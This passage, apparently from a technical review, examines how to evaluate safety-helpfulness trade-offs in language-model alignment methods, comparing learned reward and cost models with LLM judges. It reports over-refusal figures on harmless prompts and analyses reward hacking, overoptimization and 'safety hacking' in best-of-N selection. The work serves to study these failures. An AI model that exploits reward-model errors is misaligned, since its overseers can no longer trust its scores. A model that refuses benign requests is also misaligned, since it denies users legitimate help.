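| Best-of-N, λ = 0 | Highly harmful | Much the same ratings at all three weights, comparable to SafeDPO |
| Best-of-N, λ = 0.6 | More helpful than SafeDPO, with competitive harmlessness | As above |
| Best-of-N, λ = 2.0 | Less helpful, only slightly less harmful | As above |
| CD-Q | Less helpful than SFT; harmlessness rises with λ | Best of the token-level methods; harmlessness rises with λ |
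| ARGS and PARGS | Less helpful than SFT | Poor helpfulness; harmlessness rises with λ |
| Safe RLHF | Best trade-off overall | Best trade-off overall |

Chittepu and colleagues plot the Qwen results but don't discuss them. Those averages use only a quarter of the prompts, so they are about half as precise. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which evaluator was closer to human judgment. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and a current judge might give different ratings.

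The two cost models' absolute scores don't seem to match either. In the budget sweep, the selector's own cost model gave responses at λ = 0 an average cost of about −3.5, which would be well within the harmless range if zero marked its safety boundary. The unified cost model scored the responses at λ = 0 as highly harmful, so only changes between settings are safe to compare.

### Whether merged ratings explain the flat scores

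Chittepu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which they conclude tends to combine helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Across all methods and values of λ, the judge's ratings of the two had a Pearson correlation of 0.73, compared with only 0.13 for the learned models' scores. Since λ trades helpfulness against harmlessness, the ratings of a judge that combines them should change little as λ changes. Chittepu and colleagues therefore recommend the learned models for measuring the trade-off, with the judge as a supplementary measure of overall quality.

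The judge's instructions may have caused some of the merging. The conference version, *SafeDPO* by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), prints them in full. The harmlessness instructions list 14 kinds of harm, but they also include a higher score for following the user's instructions. Once a response is safe, "it has to try to bring more helpful information" to score well. Even a judge that followed these instructions perfectly would give overlapping ratings. Before attributing the merging to the judge itself, someone could remove those two criteria and rerun the judge on the saved responses.

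Even if the judge did merge the ratings, it doesn't follow that they would stay flat. Suppose both ratings reflect a single quality in which avoiding one unit of cost is worth v units of reward. That quality stays level only if the loss in reward exactly cancels the gain from lower cost. On the selector's scores, every swap between λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 gives up less than 0.6 of reward per unit of cost avoided, and every swap between 0.6 and 2.0 gives up more. If v is at least 0.6, quality rises over the first step. If v is at most 0.6, it falls over the second. No value of v keeps it level throughout, unless the selected responses barely change. (This assumes that the judge's impression follows the selector's rewards and costs, which may be false.)

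The token-level results also don't fit the explanation well. The judge's harmlessness ratings rose with λ for CD-Q, ARGS and PARGS, so any merging didn't hide the effect of λ for those methods. Perhaps they lost little helpfulness as λ rose, which would leave little to cancel the gain in harmlessness. The written results don't report whether this happened, but the plotted points could show it.

### Other studies that scored responses both ways

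Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They scored eight fine-tuned models on about 800 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with the unified Beaver models and once with GPT-4. Three of the models used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of responses. DPO-Helpful was trained on helpfulness preferences, DPO-Harmless on harmlessness preferences, and DPO-SafeBetter on helpfulness pairs in which the preferred response was safe. SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then safety, and P-SACPO is a variant of it.

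Five annotators also labelled responses from three of the models, two per model for each of 100 questions. The reward scores in this table are rescaled so that SFT is 0 and DPO-Helpful is 10.

| Model | Helpfulness: reward model | Helpfulness: GPT-4 | Helpful: people | Safe: cost model | Safe: GPT-4 | Safe: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Helpful | 10.00 | 4.32 | – | 37.6% | 43.4% | – |
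| SFT | 0.00 | 4.25 | 86.8% | 45.5% | 53.0% | 43.0% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 9.08 | 5.43 | – | 49.8% | 58.7% | – |
| DPO-Harmless | 0.52 | 6.69 | – | 75.7% | 83.8% | – |
| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 7.69 | – | 85.5% | 94.1% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 7.68 | 49.7% | 89.0% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 7.59 | – | 89.6% | 96.1% | – |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 8.14 | 49.9% | 96.9% | 100.0% | 94.3% |

The two evaluators rank the eight models in the same order by share of safe responses, except for Safe RLHF and SACPO, which are nearly tied and swap places. The evaluators' average harmlessness scores correlate at 0.98 across the models.

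The reward model and GPT-4 disagree about helpfulness. The reward model ranks DPO-Helpful first, while GPT-4 ranks it seventh. GPT-4's helpfulness ratings have a correlation of −0.26 with the reward model's helpfulness scores and 0.97 with the cost model's harmlessness scores. Average helpfulness and average harmlessness correlate at 0.99 for GPT-4 and −0.41 for the learned models.

This supports the claim that judges merge the two ratings, although the judge here was GPT-4, not GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4 merged them in a particular way, by rating unsafe answers as unhelpful. For a request for the best scams for taking people's money, it rated a detailed list of scams 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and a short answer that suggested starting a business or a side job 8 out of 10. If GPT-4o-mini behaved the same way, lowering harm should have raised both of its ratings instead of leaving them flat.

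Human annotators disagreed with both evaluators about helpfulness. They rated 86.8% of the SFT model's responses helpful, compared with about half for Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, while the reward model and GPT-4 both scored SFT lowest of the eight models. Kim and colleagues attribute this to different definitions of helpfulness. They had told their annotators to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so a working answer to a cruel request counted as helpful and a kind redirection didn't. The annotators who labelled the Safe RLHF data often rated such redirections helpful. A team has to choose between these definitions, neither of which is wrong, before it can say which evaluator measures helpfulness better.

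Kim and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of safety by having a newer judge, GPT-5.1, compare responses in pairs and counting only the pairs in which both responses were safe. GPT-5.1 found SafeDPO more helpful than DPO-Helpful in 84.50% of all pairs, but in only 62.11% of the safe pairs. A good part of SafeDPO's apparent advantage in helpfulness therefore came from safety, or from the prompts on which DPO-Helpful happened to be unsafe. SafeDPO still won among the safe pairs, whereas the reward model ranked DPO-Helpful higher over all responses. Merging safety with helpfulness may therefore not explain the whole disagreement. Applying the same filter to the reward model's scores would make the comparison fairer.

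*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset. Its method, Bregman Safety Optimization, generalises SafeDPO. The paper scores responses with the unified Beaver models and with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge. The judge's helpfulness instructions match Kim and colleagues' almost word for word, but its safety instructions require only a verdict of safe or unsafe and don't mention helpful information.

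Both evaluators ranked BSO first on helpfulness and safety, and SFT last on safety. The reward model and DeepSeek-V4 both rated SFT competitive on helpfulness, whereas GPT-4 ranked it last in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. This may be because a newer judge with a cleaner safety question rates helpfulness and safety more independently, but Nguyen and colleagues also used a different base model, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

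| Study | Where the learned models and the judge agree | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues | Safe RLHF has the best trade-off; ARGS and PARGS are poor on helpfulness; CD-Q becomes less harmful as λ rises | Whether λ changes best-of-N responses; how good CD-Q is overall |
| Kim and colleagues | Almost the whole order on safety; SFT is the least helpful | Most of the order on helpfulness, especially DPO-Helpful and DPO-SafeBetter |
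| Nguyen and colleagues | BSO is best on both measures; SFT is the least safe | No clear reversal in the written results |

Rankings from different studies are hard to combine. Using the same unified Beaver models as evaluators, Kim and colleagues found SafeDPO ahead of Safe RLHF on both measures, while Chittepu and colleagues found Safe RLHF ahead. Chittepu and colleagues used different base models and had to write their own version of SafeDPO because no public code existed.

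Agreement on rankings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the eight models of Kim and colleagues range from 38% to 97% safe by the cost model's count, and most evaluators could tell those extremes apart. Moving λ from 0 to 0.6 within the same candidate pools may change safety much less. Nguyen and colleagues varied the strength of their safety penalty but scored the results only with the Beaver models. Kim and colleagues varied a safety margin used in training and scored the results with both kinds of evaluator. The share of safe responses stayed high at every setting under both, so there was little change for either to detect.

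### A change too small to show on the plot

GPT-4o-mini's ratings may have been nearly right, because the responses changed little. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.6, average cost fell by 0.63 on the selector's scale. Across the eight models of Kim and colleagues, GPT-4's average harmlessness rating was about 0.7 points higher for each one-unit decrease in unified cost. If GPT-4o-mini's ratings followed the same rate, and if the selector's cost units matched the unified model's, its average rating would have risen by about 0.4 points, and by about another 0.2 from λ = 0.6 to λ = 2.0. Both increases would look flat on an axis from 1 to 10.

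Both assumptions are uncertain, but the estimate suggests that the two evaluators could have measured the same change. One plot may show a clear slope and the other a nearly level line only because their axes cover different ranges. Anyone with the plotted values can check this by multiplying the drop in unified cost by 0.7 and comparing the result with the change in the judge's score.

In a hypothetical example, raising λ changes the selected response on one prompt in ten, and the judge rates the new responses 3 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The overall average then rises by only 0.3, but with 1,024 prompts the standard error of that difference is about 0.04, provided unchanged responses keep their old ratings. The average would look flat even though the increase was statistically clear. Chittepu and colleagues describe the ratings as largely stable but give no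 intervals for the differences, so their description is consistent with either no change or a rise of 0.3.

Learned models sometimes give flat results too. Kim and colleagues used the unified Beaver models, without a language-model judge, to score MoCAN, a fine-tuning method from Huang and colleagues, at several penalty weights (λ). The share of safe responses rose from 40.5% at λ = 0.1 to 49.8% at λ = 2.0, but the helpfulness score was 5.97 at both weights.

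The unified models' ratings are evidence against this explanation. They rated the responses at λ = 0 as highly harmful and those at λ = 0.6 as competitive with SafeDPO, and people should be able to see a change that large. Researchers could settle whether the judge was right by counting the prompts on which the selection changed and having people compare the old and new responses on those prompts. The judge was right if people mostly saw no difference.

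From λ = 0.6 to 2.0, even the learned models found only a marginal gain in harmlessness, so a flat harmlessness rating from the judge isn't a fault. The learned models and the judge disagree about lost helpfulness, and BeaverTails is a poor test of that because refusing its provocative questions is often a good response. Excessive caution is easier to see on harmless questions. On 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, GPT-5.1 classified 12.4% of SafeDPO's responses as full or partial refusals, compared with 3.2% of Safe RLHF's, even though GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the more helpful of the two on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Running the three values of λ on harmless questions would show whether λ = 2.0 makes the system less useful, and the judge might well detect the difference.

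### A ten-point scale that runs out of room

An average over 1,024 responses can still show a change when scores are rounded to whole numbers, because some responses cross from one score to the next. But the scale hides changes if most responses already have the top score.

GPT-4's ratings show this kind of crowding. For the four safest models in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, average harmlessness on the unified cost model's scale ranged from 3.63 to 5.97. GPT-4's averages for the same models were between 9.34 and 9.92, close to its maximum of 10. Safe RLHF had the lowest harmlessness of the four according to the cost model and the second highest according to GPT-4. If the best-of-N responses were already near 9 at λ = 0, GPT-4o-mini's scores had little room to rise with any improvement.

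How the judge reports its verdict also matters. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the harmlessness of Safe RLHF and SFT responses. When GPT-4 rated each response separately, 46.75% of the pairs tied. When it judged both responses together, under instructions taken from the Safe RLHF work, 6.80% tied, and the share won by Safe RLHF rose from 45.98% to 84.85%. The instructions also differed, so the rating method may not explain the whole change, but separate ratings evidently missed many differences.

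However, GPT-4o-mini used the same scale for CD-Q, ARGS and PARGS, and its harmlessness ratings rose with λ for all three. The scale could therefore have hidden the effect in best-of-N only if the best-of-N responses started nearer the top. Counting how many of them scored 9 or 10 at λ = 0 would test this. If few did, the scale did not hide the effect. If many did, showing the judge the λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 responses side by side in random order would reveal whether it can tell them apart.

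### Evaluators that share the selector's training data

The unified Beaver models' scores could also have overstated the effect of λ. The selector's models were trained on BeaverTails and the unified models on PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets from the same group. If annotators for both datasets marked down responses for alarming words in harmless contexts, for example, the selector would pick fewer such responses as λ rose, and the unified cost model would score this as an improvement that other people might not see.

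Kim and colleagues show how much it can matter when an evaluator shares an origin with the models used in training. They scored Safe RLHF and SafeDPO with both the unified models and the first-round Beaver models, which closely resemble the reward and cost models used to train Safe RLHF.

| Evaluator | Measure | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round Beaver models | Helpfulness | 10.00 | 1.35 |
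| First-round Beaver models | Harmlessness | 11.82 | 7.65 |
| Unified Beaver models | Helpfulness | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Unified Beaver models | Harmlessness | 3.63 | 5.97 |

Scores from different evaluators aren't on the same scale, but the order within each row is meaningful, and it reverses between evaluators on both measures. The first-round cost model gave Safe RLHF the better average harmlessness score but classified fewer of its responses as safe (91.25%, against 96% for SafeDPO), so its lead came partly from extreme scores on responses that were already safe.

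In the best-of-N experiment, the selector and the unified models are less closely related than that, and choosing among 20 responses exploits scoring errors less than reinforcement learning does, so I expect any distortion to be smaller. The outside judge's flat ratings fit this explanation, but an insensitive judge would also produce flat ratings. The token-level results are some evidence against the explanation, because those methods followed scores learned from the same BeaverTails comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini still rated their responses as less harmful when λ rose.

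Only an evaluator that was not trained on the same labels could separate the two possibilities, and human raters would be the best choice. If they found about as much improvement as the unified cost model recorded, shared data would not be a serious problem here, but if they found much less, the learned models' clear trade-off would be partly an artefact of that data. A safety classifier trained on another organisation's labels would be a cheaper but coarser substitute.

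### What a correlation across methods can show

The figure of 0.73 mixes differences between methods with differences between responses, and the first kind can produce a high correlation alone. Imagine two methods. Within each one, the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but one method's averages are d points lower on both. If the two methods contribute equally many responses, the pooled correlation is

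(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

For d = 3 this is 0.69, close to the reported value, even though the two ratings are independent within each method. A method that sometimes produces garbled text could raise the correlation in this way, since a judge may give garbled text low marks for everything. GPT-4o-mini rated ARGS and PARGS as poor on helpfulness at every λ. If it also rated them lower on harmlessness than the fine-tuned models, including them would have raised the correlation.

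The same mixture affects the learned models' correlation of 0.13. The unified models scored the token-level methods as less helpful than SFT but more harmless, which lowers the correlation. Leaving those methods out could change both figures and the difference between them.

Chittepu and colleagues also don't state whether they correlated individual ratings or the averages for each method and λ. If they used averages, with one for each of the three fine-tuned models and three for each of the four other methods, there were only 15 points. A correlation of 0.13 from 15 independent points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.6, and averages from the same method aren't independent. Correlations between individual ratings would be much more precise but would still combine responses from different methods.

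Garbled text is unlikely to explain everything, because all eight of Kim and colleagues' models were ordinary fine-tuned ones and GPT-4's average safety and helpfulness ratings still correlated at 0.99. But this is again a correlation across methods. It shows that GPT-4 rates safer models as more helpful, not how GPT-4o-mini compares two candidates from one pool.

One can test whether the judge merges its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings by using the prompts on which raising λ changed the selected response. For each prompt, the old response's helpfulness rating is subtracted from the new one's, and the same is done for harmlessness. The two differences are then correlated across prompts, without using method averages. If they rise and fall together while people call the new responses safer but less helpful, the judge is merging the ratings in the way that Chittepu and colleagues suggest.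 If the correlation is near zero, something else must explain the flat scores.

A low correlation doesn't show that the learned models are accurate, since two columns of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Zero isn't the right target either, because the relationship between safety and helpfulness depends on how they are defined. Under the definition that Kim and colleagues gave their annotators, safer models were less helpful, while under the Safe RLHF definition a considerate refusal can count as both safe and helpful. The learned models' separate scores are a reason to try them first for measuring λ, but those scores still need to match human judgments on the responses that λ changes.

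## When learned reward and cost models can be trusted as evaluators

Learned models have practical advantages for measuring the effect of λ. Their scores are continuous, so they can reflect a small difference between two refusals. Scoring a response takes one pass through a network of about seven billion parameters. Anyone who keeps the weights can repeat the measurement years later and get the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences, whereas a company may change or withdraw a judge it serves online. Using a reward model and a cost model also gives separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

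Learned evaluators are also inexpensive enough to score every candidate once. Because best-of-N always returns one of these candidates, a team can then calculate the evaluator's averages for any λ without further scoring. For 1,024 prompts with 20 candidates each, the team needs 20,480 scores.

But a wrong score can be just as continuous, cheap and repeatable as a right one.

### Accuracy against human labels

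The most direct evidence on the Beaver models comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested them against held-out human labels. The unified cost model was about 86% accurate in classifying whether a response was harmful and 70% accurate in identifying which of two responses was more harmful. The cost models from the three separate rounds were 74% to 76% accurate on the comparisons, but each was tested only on data from its own round.

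Accuracy on the harmful-or-harmless labels dropped from 95.62% in the first round to about 85% in the next two. From the second round on, researchers added prompts designed to break the model's safety training, which may explain the drop. If so, a team with unusual prompts will probably get lower accuracy than the published figure.

Averages can be more reliable than single labels. The unified cost model scored roughly half of Alpaca-7B's responses on the harmful side of zero, and people labelled 53.08% of them harmful. But Alpaca-7B generated the responses for the first round of training data, so agreement could be worse for a model whose responses were not in that data.

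Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RewardBench* that annotator disagreement limits accuracy to 60% to 70% on some older preference data. Their benchmark uses pairs of responses in which one is better for a checkable reason. The right choice is a refusal in 490 of the 740 safety pairs, and a real answer to a harmless question containing alarming words in the other 250.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by asking models to pick the one correct response out of four. Its 450 safety prompts test whether a model correctly prefers refusal or compliance for each request. Malik and colleagues checked every example by hand.

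| Test | Learned model | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues: which of two responses is more harmful | Unified Beaver cost model | 70.4% | 50% |
| Lambert and colleagues: safety pairs | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92.2% | 50% |
| Malik and colleagues: safety, one of four | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 25% |

On the last of these tests, two general models prompted as judges, Claude Opus 4 (89.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (88.1%), scored lower than the Skywork model. Both date from 2025, and their providers' safety filters may have blocked some of the requests.

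The rows use different models, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the tests. But the two benchmarks consist of clear cases, while Dai and colleagues' pairs include many close ones. Changing λ can produce either kind of case. An accuracy above 90% is plausible when the change replaces a shoplifting plan with a refusal, but accuracy is probably closer to 70% when it replaces one refusal with another.

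Unlike the Beaver pair, which scores helpfulness and safety separately, the Skywork model gives a single score for overall quality, so it can't show helpfulness falling while safety rises.

An accuracy of 86% is good enough to detect the effect of a change in λ if the errors are random. Suppose the true share of harmful responses falls from 30% to 20%, and the cost model mislabels 14% of both harmful and harmless responses. The measured share then falls from 35.6% to 28.4%, a drop of 7.2 points instead of 10. Random errors shrink the measured effect but don't reverse it, and a larger sample makes up for the lost precision.

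Malik and colleagues found that reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to produce better results in best-of-N selection. They used 113 reward models to select from pools of 16 responses on seven tests, which covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. The models' average benchmark scores and average results correlated at 0.87. However, none of the tests measured safety, and the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar link for another benchmark, but only for code and mathematics.

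Benchmark scores are a weaker guide to a reward model's usefulness in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that top-scoring reward models often failed to help when they were built on a different base model from the one being trained.

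Even in best-of-N, these results concern selection, which only requires putting the best response first. An evaluator of λ also has to get the size of the differences roughly right.

### Why the selector can't measure its own success

The calculation with 14% errors assumed that the errors are independent of which responses the system returns, but they aren't when the same model selects those responses.

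Suppose that all responses to a prompt are equally good, with a true reward of 0, and that the reward model's error on each is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. A single response then scores 0 on average. If the system draws two and returns the one with the higher score, that score is +1 unless both errors were −1, so it averages 0.5. For N responses the average is

1 − 2 · (1/2)^N,

which is 0.875 for N = 4 and almost exactly 1 for N = 20. The true reward is still 0. By its own scores, the selector has gained a full point, and all of it is error.

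Economists call this the winner's curse. The winner of an auction usually pays too much, because the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value most.

Actual responses differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. Suppose true rewards and errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 20 responses then has an average score of about 2.64 and an average true reward of about 1.32, so half of the apparent improvement is error.

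The same thing happens to costs, which matters for judging λ. At λ = 0 the selector ignores cost, so errors in the cost scores of the returned responses average zero. As λ grows, the selector increasingly favours responses whose cost the model underestimates. Under the same assumptions, and with reward and cost unrelated, moving from λ = 0 to a very large λ lowers the selector's average cost score by 2.64 but the true average cost by only 1.32.

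The selector's scores also exaggerate the drop in reward. By those scores, average reward falls from 2.64 to 0, while the true average falls from 1.32 to 0. A trade-off curve drawn with the selector's scores therefore overstates both the safety gained and the helpfulness lost. In the budget sweep for Llama, the same cost model selected the responses and measured the 0.63 drop in average cost, so the real drop was probably smaller.

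### When more candidates make the result worse

In the example with normal errors, the true reward keeps rising with N, but more slowly than the score. In other cases, it can fall if the very highest scores belong mostly to bad responses.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effects of selecting too strongly on a learned reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In experiments of this kind, a fixed "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment, and researchers train proxy reward models on its preferences. Past some point, selecting more strongly for a high proxy score lowers the gold score.

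Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the pattern by replacing each proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's responses. The top percentile among n random draws has the density n · u^(n−1), which piles up near 1 as n grows. If t(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the returned response has an average true reward of

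f(n) = ∫ t(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

Suppose the proxy is perfect for the bottom 95% of responses, so t(u) = u, but the top 5% are worthless responses that it scores too highly, so t(u) = 0. Then f(n) = n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1).

| Candidates | Chance of returning a worthless response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.32 |
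| 100 | 99% | 0.01 |

The proxy's score rises with each increase in the number of candidates. The actual result is best with four candidates here, and by 20 it is worse than with no selection.

Let t(u) be the true reward at quantile u of the proxy reward, and f(n) the expected true reward under best-of-n. If t changes direction at most once, f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so there is a single best n to search for. Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. With t(u) = 1 + u − 2u^10 + u^100, for example, f is 1.33 at n = 1, 1.35 at n = 2, 0.65 at n = 50 and 0.93 at n = 1,000, so it turns twice. In practice, a good result at one n is weak evidence about a much larger n, so it is worth measuring several.

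*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It proves that best-of-N can be optimal when N is ideal and the base model is likely enough to produce good responses, but that it suffers from reward hacking when N is large. It also proposes an algorithm that penalises high scores when they are uncertain, and proves that the algorithm's performance doesn't degrade as N grows.

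Khalaf and colleagues also tested the pattern with trained models. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters had written 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The gold standard was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, and the proxies had only 44 million parameters. In some runs where a quarter of the proxy's training labels were noisy, the gold score rose and then fell as n grew. If a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to select at all.

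The unified Beaver cost model is about 150 times as large as those proxies, so the experiment doesn't imply that best-of-20 with a good reward model makes responses worse. The overestimate is harder to avoid, because it starts at N = 2 and requires only some error in the scores.

### A second model may share the errors

One remedy is to select with one model and evaluate with another. This works better when the two models make different mistakes.

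In the example with normal errors and 20 candidates, the returned response had a true reward of 1.32 and a selector score of 2.64. Suppose a second model has errors of the same size, with a correlation of ρ with the selector's errors. Its average score for the returned response is

1.32 + 1.32ρ.

If the errors are unrelated, the second model gives the right average, even though it is no more accurate than the selector on single responses. With ρ = 0.5 it gives 1.98, and with ρ = 1 it is as wrong as the selector.

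In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much overlap comes from the base network. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary held-out data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

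The model used to select the best-of-n responses gave them the highest average score, as expected. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy as that model also overrated them, while models from other copies scored them significantly lower. This gap persisted in larger models. When two models from different copies each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on the summarisation and dialogue tasks.

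Two reward models can therefore score equally well on a held-out test and still disagree considerably about the responses that one of them selects. The result also weakens the common safeguard of splitting the preference data in half and training the selector on one half and the evaluator on the other. If both start from the same pretrained network, the evaluator will tend to overrate the selector's choices.

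Pretraining reward models differently doesn't remove errors that come from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models into each ensemble, for example by taking the median score, and the ensembles resisted reward hacking better than single models. But when all five models shared a bias, the ensemble had it too. After reinforcement learning with the ensembles, summaries were still too long when the target was quality and too short when it was factual accuracy, and assistants still overused stock answer formats.

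Later research hasn't overturned this. *UMM-RM* (2025) proposes another way of combining reward models. It reviews several kinds of ensemble that need less compute and notes that a single model can still inherit systematic biases. One paper it reviews stresses that the reward signals have to be diverse.

Cost models also have arbitrary zero points, so an evaluator that takes the median of several models' scores would partly reflect each model's constant offset. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by penalising the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair.

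The selector and the unified Beaver models in Chittepu and colleagues' experiment were trained on data from the same group. Their ρ is probably between 0 and 1, but nobody has measured it.

### Safety hacking: errors in the filter and the reward model combine

Selection can also involve two imperfect models, for example when a reward model picks among the candidates that a hard filter accepts. Wachi and colleagues show that reward selection can magnify the filter's mistakes. They call it safety hacking when the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe.

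The filter first accepts a few unsafe responses (contamination). The reward model then chooses the highest-scoring accepted response. If the unsafe ones tend to score highest, it returns them more often than a random choice among the accepted responses would (amplification).

The mathematics compares two probabilities. For one random draw from the base model, let A(t) be the probability that the response is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe response. If no safe accepted response scores above t and at least one unsafe one does, the system must return an unsafe response. With N draws, the probability of that event is

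(1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N,

so the chance of safety hacking is at least this large, whatever t is.

In the simplest case, 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. Then A(t) = 0 and B(t) = 0.01 for a suitable t, and the bound is 18% at N = 20, 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

The general condition allows t to rise with N. The probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if there are thresholds for which N · A(t) goes to zero while N · B(t) grows without bound. This requires almost all responses with sufficiently high rewards to be unsafe. The condition concerns the upper tail of the scores, so average accuracy doesn't show whether it holds. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which a fraction ε of responses are unsafe but accepted, and the average errors of both models shrink to zero along with ε. Even then, about 3/ε candidates are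 enough to make safety hacking 95% likely.

Their toy simulation illustrates the condition. The filter accepts 40% of responses: 39% are safe and 1% are unsafe. The true reward is 0.8 for the safe accepted responses and 0.2 for the unsafe ones. The learned reward adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

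Adding candidates caused harm only when the reward model's errors pushed unsafe responses to the top of the ranking. In one control, the system picked at random among accepted responses, and the unsafe share stayed near its starting level. In another, the noise was the same for safe and unsafe responses, and the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32 because the system selected the better responses.

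The toy result looks less alarming for small pools. With the same settings and N = 20, the selected response is unsafe about 4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a random accepted response.

### The experiment with language models

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests and used another 179 for calibration. They drew 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, filtered the responses, and the first-round Beaver reward model picked among those that passed. A separate classifier from the HarmBench project labeled which of the selected responses were unsafe.

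The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. Wachi and colleagues then replaced the Beaver reward model with the Skywork model that did so well on the benchmark, keeping the responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. With Skywork, the unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8% over the same increase in candidates.

In some of the unsafe selections, no safe response had passed the filter. In the others, an unsafe response had received a higher reward than a safe one.

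| Unsafe selections at N = 256 | Beaver reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No safe response available | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe response beat a safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The difference comes entirely from the second row, so the choice of reward model determined whether more candidates made the system safer or less safe. When ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, filtered the responses and the Beaver reward model selected among them, the unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. That increase is smaller and less certain, but it also came from unsafe responses getting the highest reward scores.

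The three evaluators would have given different results for the Beaver runs. Llama Guard would have found no unsafe responses at any N, because the system only returns responses that Llama Guard has accepted. The Beaver reward model's scores rose steadily, while scores from GPT-5-mini, a small general model from OpenAI prompted as a judge, fell. GPT-5-mini's instructions were to give a full score to safe responses that satisfied a legitimate request, and zero to responses that were unsafe or useless.

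Wachi and colleagues conclude that selection was exploiting errors in the reward model, but that may be only part of the explanation. The annotators for the Beaver reward model judged helpfulness separately from harm, so a fuller answer to a harmful question can deserve its higher reward. The model may have scored helpfulness correctly in this narrow sense while the responses became less acceptable overall. Labels for helpfulness alone would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment had none.

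Wachi and colleagues' result is evidence against always preferring learned models to a judge. The judge combined safety and usefulness in one score, which makes it harder to see how λ trades one for the other. In this experiment, though, the combined score was the better warning of deterioration, and the HarmBench classifier's results moved in the same direction. The experiment doesn't show that a pair of learned models would have failed, because the selections weren't scored with a cost model. The unified cost model might have detected the same deterioration, and running it on the saved responses would take little compute.

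The size of the effect is uncertain too. The HarmBench classifier and GPT-5-mini are both models, and Wachi and colleagues don't treat either as ground truth. All the prompts were harmful requests, so ordinary traffic would probably contain far fewer unsafe responses.

Wachi and colleagues also tested constrained pessimistic sampling, which caps extreme rewards and samples from the accepted responses, favoring higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. They prove an upper bound on the share of unsafe responses it returns, and this bound doesn't depend on N. The bound is loose. It is about 34% for the toy problem, where the measured share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. In the language-model experiment, the rule kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level than ordinary selection did when the Beaver model supplied the rewards. With Skywork's rewards at N = 256, it returned more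 unsafe responses than ordinary selection, 8.7% against 6.8%, because it relied less on rewards that were steering selection toward safety.

### How independent the evaluator has to be

The reward model, cost model and any safety filter that helped choose the responses shouldn't also be used to judge whether the responses improved. Their scores are still worth reporting because they show whether the selection rule and its calibration worked as intended. The evidence of improvement should come from an evaluator that was trained on different annotators' labels and started from a different pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that changing only the labels or only the pretrained network leaves some of the shared error in place.

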